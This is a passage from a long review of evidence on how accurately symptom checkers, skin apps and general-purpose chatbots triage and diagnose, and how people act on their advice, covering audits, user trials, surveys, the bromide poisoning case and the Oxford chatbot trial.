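Diagnosis seemed to improve in the Berlin study. The median checker put the right condition first in 45.5% of cases, up from 35.5%, and six of the seven checkers tested in both years did better. But the vignettes had been public since 2015, and Schmieding and colleagues point out that developers could have used them to train their software. Hill's team, which added new cases, found a median of 34.3% in the same year. The two teams tested different checkers, so the lower figure doesn't prove that developers trained on the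 old cases, but it is a reason to doubt the improvement.

Better diagnosis would not necessarily have improved triage. When checkers in the Berlin study listed the right condition first, their triage advice was still wrong 38% of the time. Developers may have attached the wrong level of urgency to some conditions. Countries also differ in when they expect people to see a doctor, though they differ less over what counts as an emergency.

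Ada's employees, with outside advisers, led a larger comparison in 2020 that tested eight checkers, including Ada's own, on 200 vignettes. Two later reviews give very different figures for the checkers' average triage accuracy in that study. *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* (Wallace, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reports 90.1%, while *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reports 25.9%.

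The two reviews seem to have counted different things. Ada's team used six levels of urgency, which makes an exact match hard, and also reported how much of the advice was safe. Advice can be safe without matching exactly, for example if it is overly cautious. The 90.1% is probably the safety figure. The checker Symptomate matched the exact level in only 11.5% of cases, yet no checker scored below 80% on the measure Wallace and colleagues used.

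Their review of ten studies found triage accuracy of 48.8% to 90.1%. Without the Ada study, the highest figure would be 67%. Checkers listed the right diagnosis first in 19% to 38% of cases, depending on the study. For WebMD alone, this figure ranged from 3% among patients with hepatitis C to 53% on a set of general cases, so a checker's average score can be a poor guide to its accuracy on a particular illness.

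More recent tests have reported higher scores for selected products. In *Evaluating the use of red flags by online symptom checkers* (2025), Ada recognised 13 of 14 emergencies. Because there were only 14 cases, its true rate could be as low as 66%. The researchers had also chosen four checkers that had done well before, and 90% of the 51 vignettes came from earlier published tests.

Employees of Platform24 tested the company's Swedish symptom checker on harder cases in *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* (2025). They based their vignettes on real patients whom earlier triage had misjudged badly enough for someone to report it to the authorities. The checker's advice was accurate in 91% of cases and safe in 94%. But such reports probably concern mostly people who were sicker than they seemed. A checker that tended to recommend urgent care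 would do well on these cases and could still send many people with minor complaints to hospital.

The best checkers may therefore have improved at recognising emergencies. The 2025 studies don't show that the typical checker has improved, because neither sampled the market as the 2015 and 2020 audits did.

### The same case, typed in by different people

A vignette cannot contain the answer to every question a symptom checker might ask. If it mentions only "a cough" and the checker asks whether the cough is dry, the person entering the case has to guess or skip the question. They also have to choose which symptom to enter first, which can determine what the checker asks next.

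*What is the suitability of clinical vignettes in benchmarking the performance*, a 2022 study by Austen El-Osta and colleagues at Imperial College London, measured how much a symptom checker's advice varies with the person entering the case. Six people separately entered 139 vignettes from the Royal College of General Practitioners into Healthily, a British checker whose maker funded the study. The triage advice they received agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.48 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

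Meczner, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Inputter Variability in Vignette Studies Assessing Web-Based Symptom Checkers*, looked for the cause using 114 of the same vignettes. Three people without medical training entered each case as they saw fit. All three received the same triage advice in 42% of cases, and in 9% each received different advice. They had chosen the same main complaint in only 18% of cases, even when the researchers ignored differences in wording. When the same people repeated the task about six months later, they got the same triage advice as before in only 50% to 60% of cases.

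Some of these differences were small, because the researchers used nine categories of advice and counted seeing a doctor within 12 hours and within 48 hours as different answers. Agreement rose when the researchers specified the main complaint and told people to reject any symptom the vignette did not mention, with all three getting the same advice in 64% of cases. Even so, the checker's diagnostic accuracy was 44% for one person and 57% for another. That gap is wider than the apparent ten-point improvement in diagnosis between 2015 and 2020, and a single assistant typed in all the cases in the 2020 study.

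Healthily, which sells a symptom checker and benefits if people distrust audits, funded the first study and employed the researchers in the second. Semigran and colleagues had found much better agreement in 2015 (a kappa of 0.9), although they checked only a sample of their vignettes. Still, the effect of stricter instructions is hard to explain unless the result depends partly on who enters the symptoms.

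Part of this variation would also occur in real use, since two people with the same illness may describe it differently. The rest comes from the vignettes, because someone reading about a stomach ache may have to make up details a patient would know, such as whether it is getting worse.

When the Imperial team asked three outside GPs to triage the vignettes, the GPs' decisions matched the Royal College's in about three-quarters of cases overall, but in only 36% of those involving self-care. Checkers' low scores on self-care cases may therefore partly reflect disagreement among doctors about who can safely stay at home.

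The choice of reference answers can change which checker ranks first. The Imperial team also had one person enter the vignettes into Ada and Babylon. They then scored all three checkers twice, first against the Royal College's answers and then against a set that combined those answers with the outside GPs' judgements.

| Suitable triage advice | Scored against the College's answers | Scored against the combined answers |
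|---|---|---|
| Ada | 61% | 42% |
| Babylon | 58% | 45% |
| Healthily | 43% | 62% |

The College had based urgency on the most likely diagnosis, while the combined answers used the most serious diagnosis on the list. Suppose a patient's chest pain is probably indigestion but could be a heart attack. Under the first method, the patient may be able to stay at home, while under the second they would need an ambulance. According to the researchers, Healthily's advice follows the second method and Ada's the first, so each did best when the scoring used the same method. In Imperial College London's *Study calls for improved methods of testing AI symptom checkers*, one of the team said the current use of vignettes "isn't serving the industry or the consumer".

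Symptom checkers also fail to process some test cases, much as skin apps fail to evaluate some images. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Symptom Checkers* reports a 2024 test with 400 vignettes, in which a checker called K Health could not process 53, 18 because it did not list the main complaint and 35 because of its age limits. Schmieding and colleagues left such cases out when they calculated triage accuracy, so a checker that covers few conditions can score as well as one that attempts every case.

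Kopka and Feufel add that the usual vignettes do not resemble the problems people bring to a checker. Textbook cases are unusually clear, and the doctors who write vignettes often know test results that no user would have. It is also unrealistic to test checkers on equal numbers of emergencies, less urgent cases and self-care cases.

The under-triage rate depends heavily on the mix of cases. In the 2020 results, checkers under-triaged 20% of all vignettes. If instead 5% of users had an emergency, 45% needed a doctor less urgently and 50% could look after themselves, checkers with the same error rates within each group would under-triage only 9% of users. Their overall accuracy would stay at about 58%, and they would still miss 21 of the 50 emergencies among every 1,000 users.

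Kopka and Feufel propose a common standard for testing symptom checkers. Researchers would start with real patients' descriptions, in realistic proportions, and have two panels of doctors agree on the answers. At least two people would enter every case, and the advice most of them received would count as the checker's answer. Checkers that did well would go on to tests with users and then to a clinical trial. Using the majority answer makes the score more stable but hides differences between users, which makes the later tests with real people more necessary.

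### Patients who entered their own symptoms

Patients can answer a symptom checker's questions about how they feel without guessing. In *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker*, Hamish Fraser and colleagues asked 40 people waiting in a Rhode Island emergency department in 2019 to use Ada before seeing a doctor. The patients did not see the app's advice. Three emergency physicians later reviewed what each patient had entered and judged the app's answers.

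Three physicians judged the triage advice given to 37 patients. A majority of them considered it right for 23 patients, safe but too cautious for nine, and unsafe for five, or 14%. With so few patients, the true rate of unsafe advice could be anywhere from about 5% to 29%. The physicians often disagreed about which advice was unsafe. For eight patients, at least one physician considered the advice unsafe, but all three agreed that it was unsafe for only two.

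For 30 patients, the researchers could compare Ada's suggestions with the emergency department's diagnosis. Ada included a correct diagnosis among its first three suggestions for 63% of them, and the physicians, working from the same answers, did so for 69%. The small difference suggests that the information patients entered limited both the app and the physicians. One patient had come in with chest pain and a headache but also told the app about eye strain and poor vision, and Ada's suggestions included age-related farsightedness.

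A larger German study, *Safety of Triage Self-assessment Using a Symptom Assessment App for Walk-in Patients*, compared Ada's advice with the hospital's own triage for 378 patients in Marburg. The app rated 34 of them (9%) as less urgent than the hospital did. A panel of doctors reviewed those cases and judged 20 (5% of all patients) to be potentially hazardous.

| Test | Who entered the symptoms | Under-triage |
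|---|---|---|
| 2015 audit, 11 checkers | Research team | 10% of vignettes |
| 2020 audit, 17 checkers | One research assistant | 20% of vignettes |
| Marburg, Ada | Patients | 9% of 378 patients |
| Rhode Island, Ada | Patients | 14% of 37 patients |

Under-triage was less common among patients than in the 2020 audit, but this doesn't show that checkers are safer in real use. Ada was one of the better checkers at recognising emergencies in that audit, and the hospital studies left out the sickest patients, so there were fewer emergencies to miss. The Rhode Island team excluded anyone critically ill, and the Marburg study covered only the three least urgent of the hospital's triage categories.

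Larger studies can have the same limitation. In *Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application*, Önler, Serin and Caglar (2026) recruited 2,274 walk-in patients at a Turkish emergency department, but only those with stable blood pressure and circulation. Some exclusions are unavoidable, because a questionnaire should not delay treatment for an emergency such as a heart attack.

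Everyone in these studies had also already decided to go to hospital. People at home who are unsure whether to go may have milder or vaguer symptoms. Like the skin-app studies, these studies leave out anyone who stayed at home because the tool wrongly reassured them. To count those people, researchers would have to enrol users when they first open the app and follow them up.

### Babylon's claim to match doctors

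Babylon, a London company that offered a symptom checker and video appointments, claimed much more than its evidence supported. In June 2018 it announced that its software had outscored the average doctor on questions from the exam that British GPs must pass. It also released a study that it said showed the checker performing as well as doctors on written cases.

*A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors*, the version the researchers later published, includes a test on 30 vignettes from an earlier audit. The checker put the right condition first in 21 of them, or 70%, while three doctors averaged 75%. The researchers had left out cases the checker was not designed for, including children's illnesses and skin conditions. Thirty vignettes were too few to show that the checker was as good as a doctor even on the remaining cases, because its true rate could have been anywhere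 from 51% to 85%.

In *The Lancet* that year, Fraser (who later led the Rhode Island study), Enrico Coiera and David Wong criticised Babylon's claim. They objected that the study was small and that doctors, not patients, had entered the symptoms, so it did not test how well ordinary users would enter them. They concluded that the study gave no convincing evidence that the checker could outperform doctors in realistic conditions, and that the checker might do much worse. In 2026, Coiera made a related argument against the Mount Sinai test's finding that ChatGPT Health had failed.

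Babylon kept growing, and by 2021 it reportedly covered 4.3 million people worldwide, according to Wallace and colleagues. They also cite press reports that its checker had mistaken heart attacks for panic attacks. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, told a doctor who had publicised such errors that it shared his concerns. Babylon went public in 2021 at a valuation of more than $4 billion and collapsed in 2023.

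Babylon collapsed because it ran out of money, which is weak evidence about how accurate its checker was. In the Imperial comparison, its triage scores were close to Ada's, so the checker may have been no worse than its main competitors. But none of them had shown that patients using a checker at home would get advice as good as a doctor's, and only Babylon had advertised that its product could provide it.

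### Checkers compared with unaided laypeople

Some people argue that a tool should be compared with what users would otherwise do. A direct comparison is possible here because Schmieding and colleagues had earlier asked 91 people without medical training how urgent each of the same 45 cases was. The table compares how well these laypeople and the checkers recognised emergencies.

| Recognising emergencies in the same 45 vignettes | Sensitivity | Specificity |
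|---|---|---|
| Median checker, 2015 | 86% | 82% |
| Median checker, 2020 | 52% | 93% |
| Median layperson | 73% | 90% |

In 2015, the median symptom checker identified more emergencies than the median layperson but also raised more false alarms. By 2020, the median checker missed almost half of the emergencies, while the median layperson missed about a quarter. However, four of the 22 checkers in the 2020 audit (Ada, Isabel, Healthwise and the Mayo Clinic's) had both higher sensitivity and higher specificity than the median layperson.

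Five other checkers did better than laypeople at deciding whether someone needed medical care at all. None of the 22 beat laypeople on both decisions. A user would therefore have to know whether their problem might be an emergency before choosing a checker, which is often what they want the checker to tell them.

One of the five, Healthy Children, lists advice and common conditions for each complaint and leaves parents to find what applies to their child, rather than analysing symptoms itself. Kopka and colleagues found that it had the highest average triage accuracy, at 69%, of any checker tested in more than one study. It covers only children, so researchers scored it on fewer cases, but the result suggests that a well-organised list of advice can be about as useful as software that asks questions.

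In the 19 studies reviewed by Kopka and colleagues, average triage accuracy per study ranged from 47% to 62% for laypeople and from 26% to 88% for checkers. Laypeople recognised 68% of emergencies on average and checkers 75%. Both were worst at recognising when self-care was enough, with averages of 36% for laypeople and 42% for checkers. Early language models did worse, at 11%. The reviewers conclude that people need the most help in deciding whether to seek care at all, and that only some checkers can give it. The averages come from studies with different cases and methods, and 17 of the 19 had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least one respect, so small differences between the averages are weak evidence of real differences in accuracy.

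These results partly support judging tools against the alternatives, because laypeople make many mistakes on their own. But the typical checker is not clearly better than its users, and someone who picks one at random from an app store may get worse advice than if they had relied on their own judgement.

The comparison is also somewhat artificial for the laypeople. They read about a stranger's symptoms, with the relevant facts already selected, and were neither ill nor frightened. At home they could have searched the web or asked a relative, as the control group in Bean and colleagues' experiment could.

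A checker that is no more accurate than its user could still help if the two made different mistakes and the user knew when to trust it. Schmieding and colleagues found that by 2020 checkers and laypeople had become similar in overall accuracy and in how often they chose too much or too little care. They may still have missed different emergencies. The researchers have published both sets of results, so others could check this case by case.

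## What people do with the advice

Wrong advice does no harm unless people act on it, and correct advice helps only those who would otherwise have decided wrongly. Researchers therefore need to measure how often users follow wrong advice and how often they ignore correct advice. Many participants in Bean and colleagues' experiment with language models did the latter.

### Measuring over-reliance

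The share of people who follow wrong advice overstates the tool's effect, because some of them would have made the same mistake alone. Suppose 70% of people decide wrongly after a tool gives them wrong advice, and 50% of similar people decide wrongly about the same cases without a tool. The advice has raised the error rate by 20 percentage points. The same comparison works for correct advice. If 30% still decide wrongly after receiving it, compared with 50% without a tool, the advice has lowered the error rate by 20 points.

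Researchers can ask each person for a decision before and after they see the advice, or they can compare users with a separate group who have no tool. The before-and-after method needs fewer people, but it can't detect the harm done when the advice confirms a wrong decision. The person gives the same answer both times, but without the tool they might have gone on to ask a relative or call a doctor.

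Average accuracy also doesn't show whose decisions the errors change. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 100 need a doctor. Without a tool, 80 of those 100 would see one, and so would 360 of the 900 who don't need to. Everyone then gets a tool that is right for 90% of users, but wrongly reassures 15 of the 100 and wrongly alarms 85 of the 900. In this example, four in five people who planned to see a doctor stay at home if the tool reassures them, and two in five who planned to stay at home go if it tells them to.

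| Per 1,000 users | No tool | The 15 would have seen a doctor | The 15 would have stayed at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who need a doctor and see one | 80 | 76 | 82 |
| People who see a doctor needlessly | 360 | about 119 | about 119 |
| Users who decide correctly | 62% | 86% | 86% |

In the middle column, 12 of the 15 people abandon a visit they needed, while only eight of the 20 who would have stayed at home see a doctor because of the tool. As a result, four fewer sick people see a doctor than would without the tool. The tool is still 90% accurate, and its users' decisions improve greatly on average because so many healthy people stay at home.

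This pattern is plausible for skin apps. A change in a mole is a good reason to see a doctor, but a single photograph can't show the change, so an app may reassure the user if the mole looks ordinary. People who aren't worried about a mole seldom photograph it, so the app has few chances to find cancers that would otherwise go unnoticed.

### Experiments in which advice changed decisions

Kopka, Schmieding and colleagues (2022), in *Determinants of Laypersons' Trust in Medical Decision Aids*, described a man with athlete's foot to 494 people in the United States and asked whether he needed medical care. A mock app then recommended the opposite of each person's answer, and 78% changed their answer to match it. Even among the 34 people who had said they were completely certain, 19 switched.

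People in the trial followed the app about equally often whether it was right or wrong. The correct answer was self-care. Of the 307 people who were right at first, 77% followed the app's wrong advice to seek care, and of the 187 who were wrong at first, 80% followed its correct advice to stay at home.

The case makes the result look more alarming than it is. A needless appointment about athlete's foot does little harm, and the researchers chose this case because people in an earlier test were about evenly split on it. People may be harder to sway about chest pain. Participants also didn't have the symptoms themselves and saw only a results screen.

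*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later tested real tools on more varied cases, using 27 descriptions that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Each of 600 people in Germany judged one case, read the advice that either Ada or ChatGPT had given on it, and judged it again. Of the 29 people who were right at first and got wrong advice from Ada, eight (28%, exact 95% confidence interval 13% to 47%) switched to a wrong answer. With ChatGPT, 14 of 36 did (39%, interval 23% to 57%). The intervals overlap so much that the difference between the tools could easily be chance. Both rates are well below the 77% in the athlete's-foot trial, which suggests that over-reliance depends heavily on the case and on how the tool presents its advice.

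The trial gives no usable figure for the opposite failure, rejecting correct advice. The paper reports that 63 of 170 people who were wrong at first accepted correct advice from Ada, but only 141 people in that group were wrong at first. For ChatGPT it reports 38 of 52. That can't be right either, because only 50 people in the group changed their answer and the group ended with two fewer correct answers than it started with, so at most 24 people can have moved from a wrong answer to the right one. The figures for people misled by wrong advice are consistent with the other totals, but the errors in these related figures are a reason for some caution.

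Overall, Ada's users went from 53.2% correct to 64.5%, a gain of 34 correct answers, 29 of them on cases suited to self-care. ChatGPT's users stayed at about 54%. They recognised five more emergencies and three more non-emergency cases that needed a doctor, but ten fewer cases in which the patient could stay at home. ChatGPT's advice made them more cautious but no more accurate. The trial took place in March 2024, so newer models might do better.

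Neither trial observed what people do about their own health. The best evidence on that comes from *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a Chinese hospital. Some patients, chosen at random, were offered a chatbot before their appointment. The chatbot attached a caution to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Patients who were offered it were 4.6 percentage points less likely to leave with a prescription, from a baseline of 87%, and 2.7 points more likely to have a test, from a baseline of 23%. Only 17% of them used the chatbot. If those people account for the whole effect, using it reduced prescriptions by 27 points and increased testing by 16.

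The chatbot's advice therefore changed real decisions, even though a doctor made the final one. Chen and colleagues did not judge whether each prescription or test was appropriate, so the changes may have helped or harmed patients. Everyone already had an appointment, so the experiment could not show whether a chatbot stops people from making one.

### Ratings of trust

Several experiments measure how much people say they trust advice rather than what they decide. In the best-known, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024; later published in *NEJM AI*), participants saw medical questions from a website with answers from either a doctor or GPT-3, an early language model. Physicians had sorted the model's answers into high and low accuracy. In the second of three experiments, 96 people who didn't know the source rated how likely they were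 to follow each answer on a scale of 1 to 5. The averages were 3.85 for low-accuracy AI answers, 4.00 for high-accuracy ones and 3.68 for doctors' answers, and the differences were not statistically significant.

This is weaker evidence of over-trust than the paper's title implies. An answer could count as low-accuracy if three of the four physicians rated its accuracy "maybe", so some of these answers were doubtful rather than dangerous. The physicians also knew that AI had written the answers. When six other physicians rated AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. The experiment suggests that people can't easily recognise a poor medical answer by reading it, but it doesn't measure over-reliance, because nobody had to make a decision and no comparison group went without advice.

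People are somewhat warier of medical advice when they are told it comes from AI. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024), 2,280 people read identical answers to medical questions and were told that a doctor, an AI or both had written them. People rated the answers as less reliable when the label mentioned AI, and in the second experiment they were also less willing to follow them. The effect was small. If one person were picked at random from those who saw the doctor label and one from those who saw a label mentioning AI, the first would be more willing to follow the advice about 59% of the time. A physician had checked all the answers for accuracy, so anyone put off by the AI label would have been ignoring good advice.

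The content of the advice may matter more than its source. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a preregistered survey experiment, people found advice from a nurse slightly more credible than advice from AI, but whether the advice felt intuitive made a larger difference. If people judge real advice the same way, they will be most likely to follow a wrong answer when it confirms what they already believed, and they will tend to dismiss correct advice that surprises them. Someone who hopes a mole is harmless, for example, would readily accept reassurance.

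### Changed plans and skipped visits

Data from real users cover far more people but seldom show whether the advice was right. In *Association of Use of Online Symptom Checkers With Patients’ Plans*, Winn, Somai and colleagues (2019) analysed 158,083 assessments on Buoy, an American symptom checker that asked users, before and after they used it, what care they intended to seek. Among those who gave a definite answer both times, 32% switched to a less urgent plan and 4% to a more urgent one.

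Some of that shift may come from the questionnaire. Users could choose self-treatment or watchful waiting only in the second question, so a person who had always meant to wait could appear to have changed their mind. The data also cover only the 12% of assessments in which users answered both questions. The shift was smaller among patients who used Ada in a British general practice. *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker* reports that 12.8% of them would have sought less urgent care and 1.2% more urgent care.

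People also don't always do what they say they intend to do. In *Patient Perspectives on the Usefulness of an Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Symptom Checker*, a survey of users, 26 people said the tool had told them to go to the emergency department, and 14 of them went. Some of the other 12 may have ignored correct advice, but others may have been right not to go, since symptom checkers often recommend more care than people need.

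Recent surveys have asked directly about chatbots. In *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese report a late-2025 Gallup survey of more than 5,500 American adults. Of those who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 14% said the advice had led them to skip a visit to a provider. Gallup puts this at 14 million people, which seems too high. The survey found that a quarter of adults, roughly 67 million people, had ever used AI for health information, and 14% of that is about 9 million.

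KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) gives higher figures for a less specific question. Of people who had asked a chatbot about their physical health, 42% did not follow up with a professional, nor did 58% of those who had asked about mental health. Many of them may never have intended to see anyone. A question about vitamins rarely needs an appointment, and about one user in five said the cost of care was a major reason for asking a chatbot.

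Gallup's question comes closer to measuring an effect, because it asks people whether the advice changed what they did. But people may not know what they would have done otherwise, and neither survey can separate a sensible decision to stay at home from a dangerous one. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful, but someone wrongly reassured by a chatbot may also find it helpful until the illness gets worse.

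Users don't seem to follow chatbots blindly. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) reports an online survey of 297 people, 63 of whom had used a chatbot for health information. About half of the 63 had followed its advice, a lower rate than for search engines or health websites. Only about a fifth had checked the information elsewhere, also a lower rate than for other sources. Yun and Bickmore describe chatbot users as more cautious, but people who check less often are less likely to discover that the advice they followed was wrong.

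### The man who replaced salt with bromide

The most widely reported case of harm concerns a 60-year-old American who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide, a former sedative he bought online. Three months later he went to an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, compared with a normal maximum of 7.3, according to Illingworth's *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*. He spent three weeks in hospital. His doctors published the case in August 2025.

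The bromide case shows that someone can poison himself after acting on what he took to be a chatbot's advice. BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity* notes that his doctors could not verify the exchange, so the case is poor evidence of what ChatGPT told him. ChatGPT may have mentioned bromide as a substitute in cleaning, for example, without suggesting that he eat it. The case also does not show what he would have done without a chatbot. He had studied nutrition at college and saw the diet as an experiment on himself, so he might have found the same idea through a web search.

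A single case also can't show how often such harm occurs, because nobody knows how many people asked similar questions and came to no harm. Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026, and none of them repeated the mistake. That mistake may therefore be rare now, but four conversations are too few to rule it out.

*How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) mentions two lawsuits against OpenAI that involve more typical medical decisions. A man in Florida alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from getting treatment before a blood clot in his lungs nearly killed him. The family of a Seattle woman with epilepsy who died after tapering off her medication alleges that ChatGPT gave her dangerous advice. These remain allegations, but if courts obtain the full conversations, those records could provide the evidence missing from the bromide case.

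### False reassurance from skin apps

There is hardly any direct evidence on whether people delay seeing a doctor after false reassurance from a skin app. Neither the clinic-based accuracy studies nor the Dutch insurer study measured how long people with a missed cancer waited. Delay is a reasonable concern, especially since most people in the athlete's-foot trial accepted advice to seek less care, but nobody knows how common it is among app users.

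A randomised study could test whether false reassurance from an app delays melanoma diagnosis. Researchers would ask people who open the app what they plan to do about their mole, then have the app rate the photograph. Everyone with a high-risk rating would see it. People with a low-risk rating would be randomly assigned to see either the rating or only a message to consult a doctor if they were worried. The researchers would then follow both low-risk groups through medical records, as Winn and colleagues recommend for symptom checkers. Among people whose melanoma the app had rated low risk, they would compare how long diagnosis took and how thick the melanoma had become. The group that saw only the message would provide the missing baseline for how long similar patients wait without false reassurance.

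The study would have to be very large. If three in every 1,000 photographed lesions were melanomas and the app missed one in five, 100,000 assessments would include only about 60 missed melanomas, or 30 in each group. At the same rates, the Dutch insurance programme's 64,128 assessments would have included about 38. A smaller study could at least measure whether people cancel their plans to see a doctor after a low-risk result, because it could use data from every user who got that result, whether or not they had cancer.

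### Disclaimers, stated confidence and when to return

The simplest remedy is a disclaimer, but newer models include one less often. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, counted how often models said they were not medical professionals or were not qualified to give medical advice. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model they tested, did so in 26.3% of its answers to 500 medical questions. Four models from 2025 averaged 0.97%.

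The share of skin photographs for which OpenAI's models included a disclaimer fell from 11.8% with a 2023 model to zero with GPT-4.5. The rate for xAI's Grok fell from 3.3% to zero, but Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still included a disclaimer for 26% of skin photographs in 2025. The paper's overall figure for medical images that year, 1.05%, seems to leave out Gemini, because the four models averaged about 7% on skin photographs alone.

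Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, and models still give that advice almost every time. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) put 227 questions from real patients to four models from 2024 and 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% recommended consulting a professional, and the models did so more forcefully for urgent cases. But about a third of the questions described problems that could wait or that people could treat themselves. At least 91% of the answers to these questions included a referral, even if every answer without one was in this group. When nearly every answer mentions a doctor, the mention itself doesn't help users decide whether to go, so they have to notice how strongly the model words it.

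Neither study tested whether users heed such messages. In the labelling experiments, mentioning AI made people less willing to follow accurate advice. A warning on every answer might reduce over-reliance, but it might also make people ignore more good advice. It would be more useful if it appeared mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong.

In interviews that accompanied the German trial, people liked Ada's estimates of how many people with their symptoms have each condition, and missed such numbers in ChatGPT's answers. One participant read that four in 100 people with their symptoms have a broken ankle, and decided to go with the most likely condition instead. Choosing the most likely condition is a sensible way to guess a diagnosis, but it is risky when deciding how urgently to get care, since a 4% chance of something dangerous can justify seeing a doctor. The researchers did not test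 whether the numbers improved anyone's decision.

Explanations could also help people spot bad advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people rarely adopted moral advice from AI when it was poorly justified. This protects users only if wrong answers come with weak reasons, and a language model can give a fluent, plausible reason for a wrong answer.

Advice on when to return is meant to limit the delay in care when reassurance turns out to be wrong. Instead of showing "low risk", an app could tell the user to photograph the mole again in a month and see a doctor if it has grown, changed colour or started to bleed, regardless of the app's second result. Reis and colleagues' scale has a category for advice to see a doctor if symptoms persist or get worse, but it records only the strongest referral in each answer, so it doesn't show how often models give this advice alongside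 a stronger referral. None of these studies show whether users come back when told to. Researchers could test that by randomly varying the message shown with a low-risk result and counting how many people take a second photograph or see a doctor.

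## Members of the public using general-purpose models

OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about healthcare, and that one in four of its more than 800 million regular users did so each week. By July the weekly number had passed 300 million, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

The 40 million people reported to use ChatGPT for health care were using the ordinary chatbot. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) gave the figure for ChatGPT as a whole on 5 January, two days before ChatGPT Health launched. Mount Sinai's press release on its triage study applied the same figure to ChatGPT Health. Even among the limited group with access to ChatGPT Health, more than 70% of health conversations took place elsewhere in ChatGPT.

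Many of the people in OpenAI's count were not asking about symptoms, since it includes questions about insurance and medical bills. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which close to 20% of health conversations with AI concerned symptoms or a particular condition. If that share held for ChatGPT's users, about 8 million people a day would be asking such questions. At that rate, three days of questions would outnumber the 23 million assessments that Ada's users completed in its first years. The comparison is rough, because someone who asks about a condition may already have a diagnosis.

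### The Oxford trial

The Oxford trial, which Bean and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, is the most informative test of whether a chatbot helps members of the public decide what to do. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action for each. The options were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, an emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could plausibly explain each case. Every scenario also included irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to work out which facts mattered.

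Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults online and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group used their normal sources, mostly a search engine or a trusted website, usually the NHS's. Participants handled up to two scenarios each, which gave 600 answers per group. They chose a course of action and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. The researchers counted an answer on conditions as correct if it named at least one condition on the doctors' list.

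The researchers also gave the full scenarios to the models alone. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in less than 44.2%.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
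| Model mentions one while chatting with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies that it named one in at most about 48% of its answers. None of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group in choosing the right course of action, and 43% of all answers to that question were right. With 600 answers per group, the trial could have missed a difference of about five percentage points in either direction.

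On the project's website, Bean and colleagues conclude that people "are better off using online searches or their own judgment". Their trial supports this for naming conditions, but not for choosing care. Rebecca Payne, the trial's lead doctor, warns in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that chatbots can fail to recognise when someone needs urgent help. The control group also tended to choose care that was not urgent enough, so the trial doesn't show that a chatbot is worse than a web search in this respect. Her warning does have some support, because people in the control group were 1.57 times as likely as chatbot users to name one of the dangerous conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags.

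The trial's best-known result is the drop from 94.9% to under 34.5% in identifying conditions. The drop in choosing the right course of action was much smaller, about 13 percentage points, but it matters more for safety, because someone with a blood clot in the lung who goes to hospital promptly does not need to know what it is. The models alone chose the wrong course of action in 44% of cases, so many participants would have received bad advice even with perfect communication. For Llama 3, the difference between the model alone and the people using it could have been due to chance.

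The scoring may also exaggerate the drop in correctly naming conditions. A longer list is more likely to include a correct answer, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. If the models listed more conditions when they worked alone, that explains part of their lead.

### Where the right answer got lost

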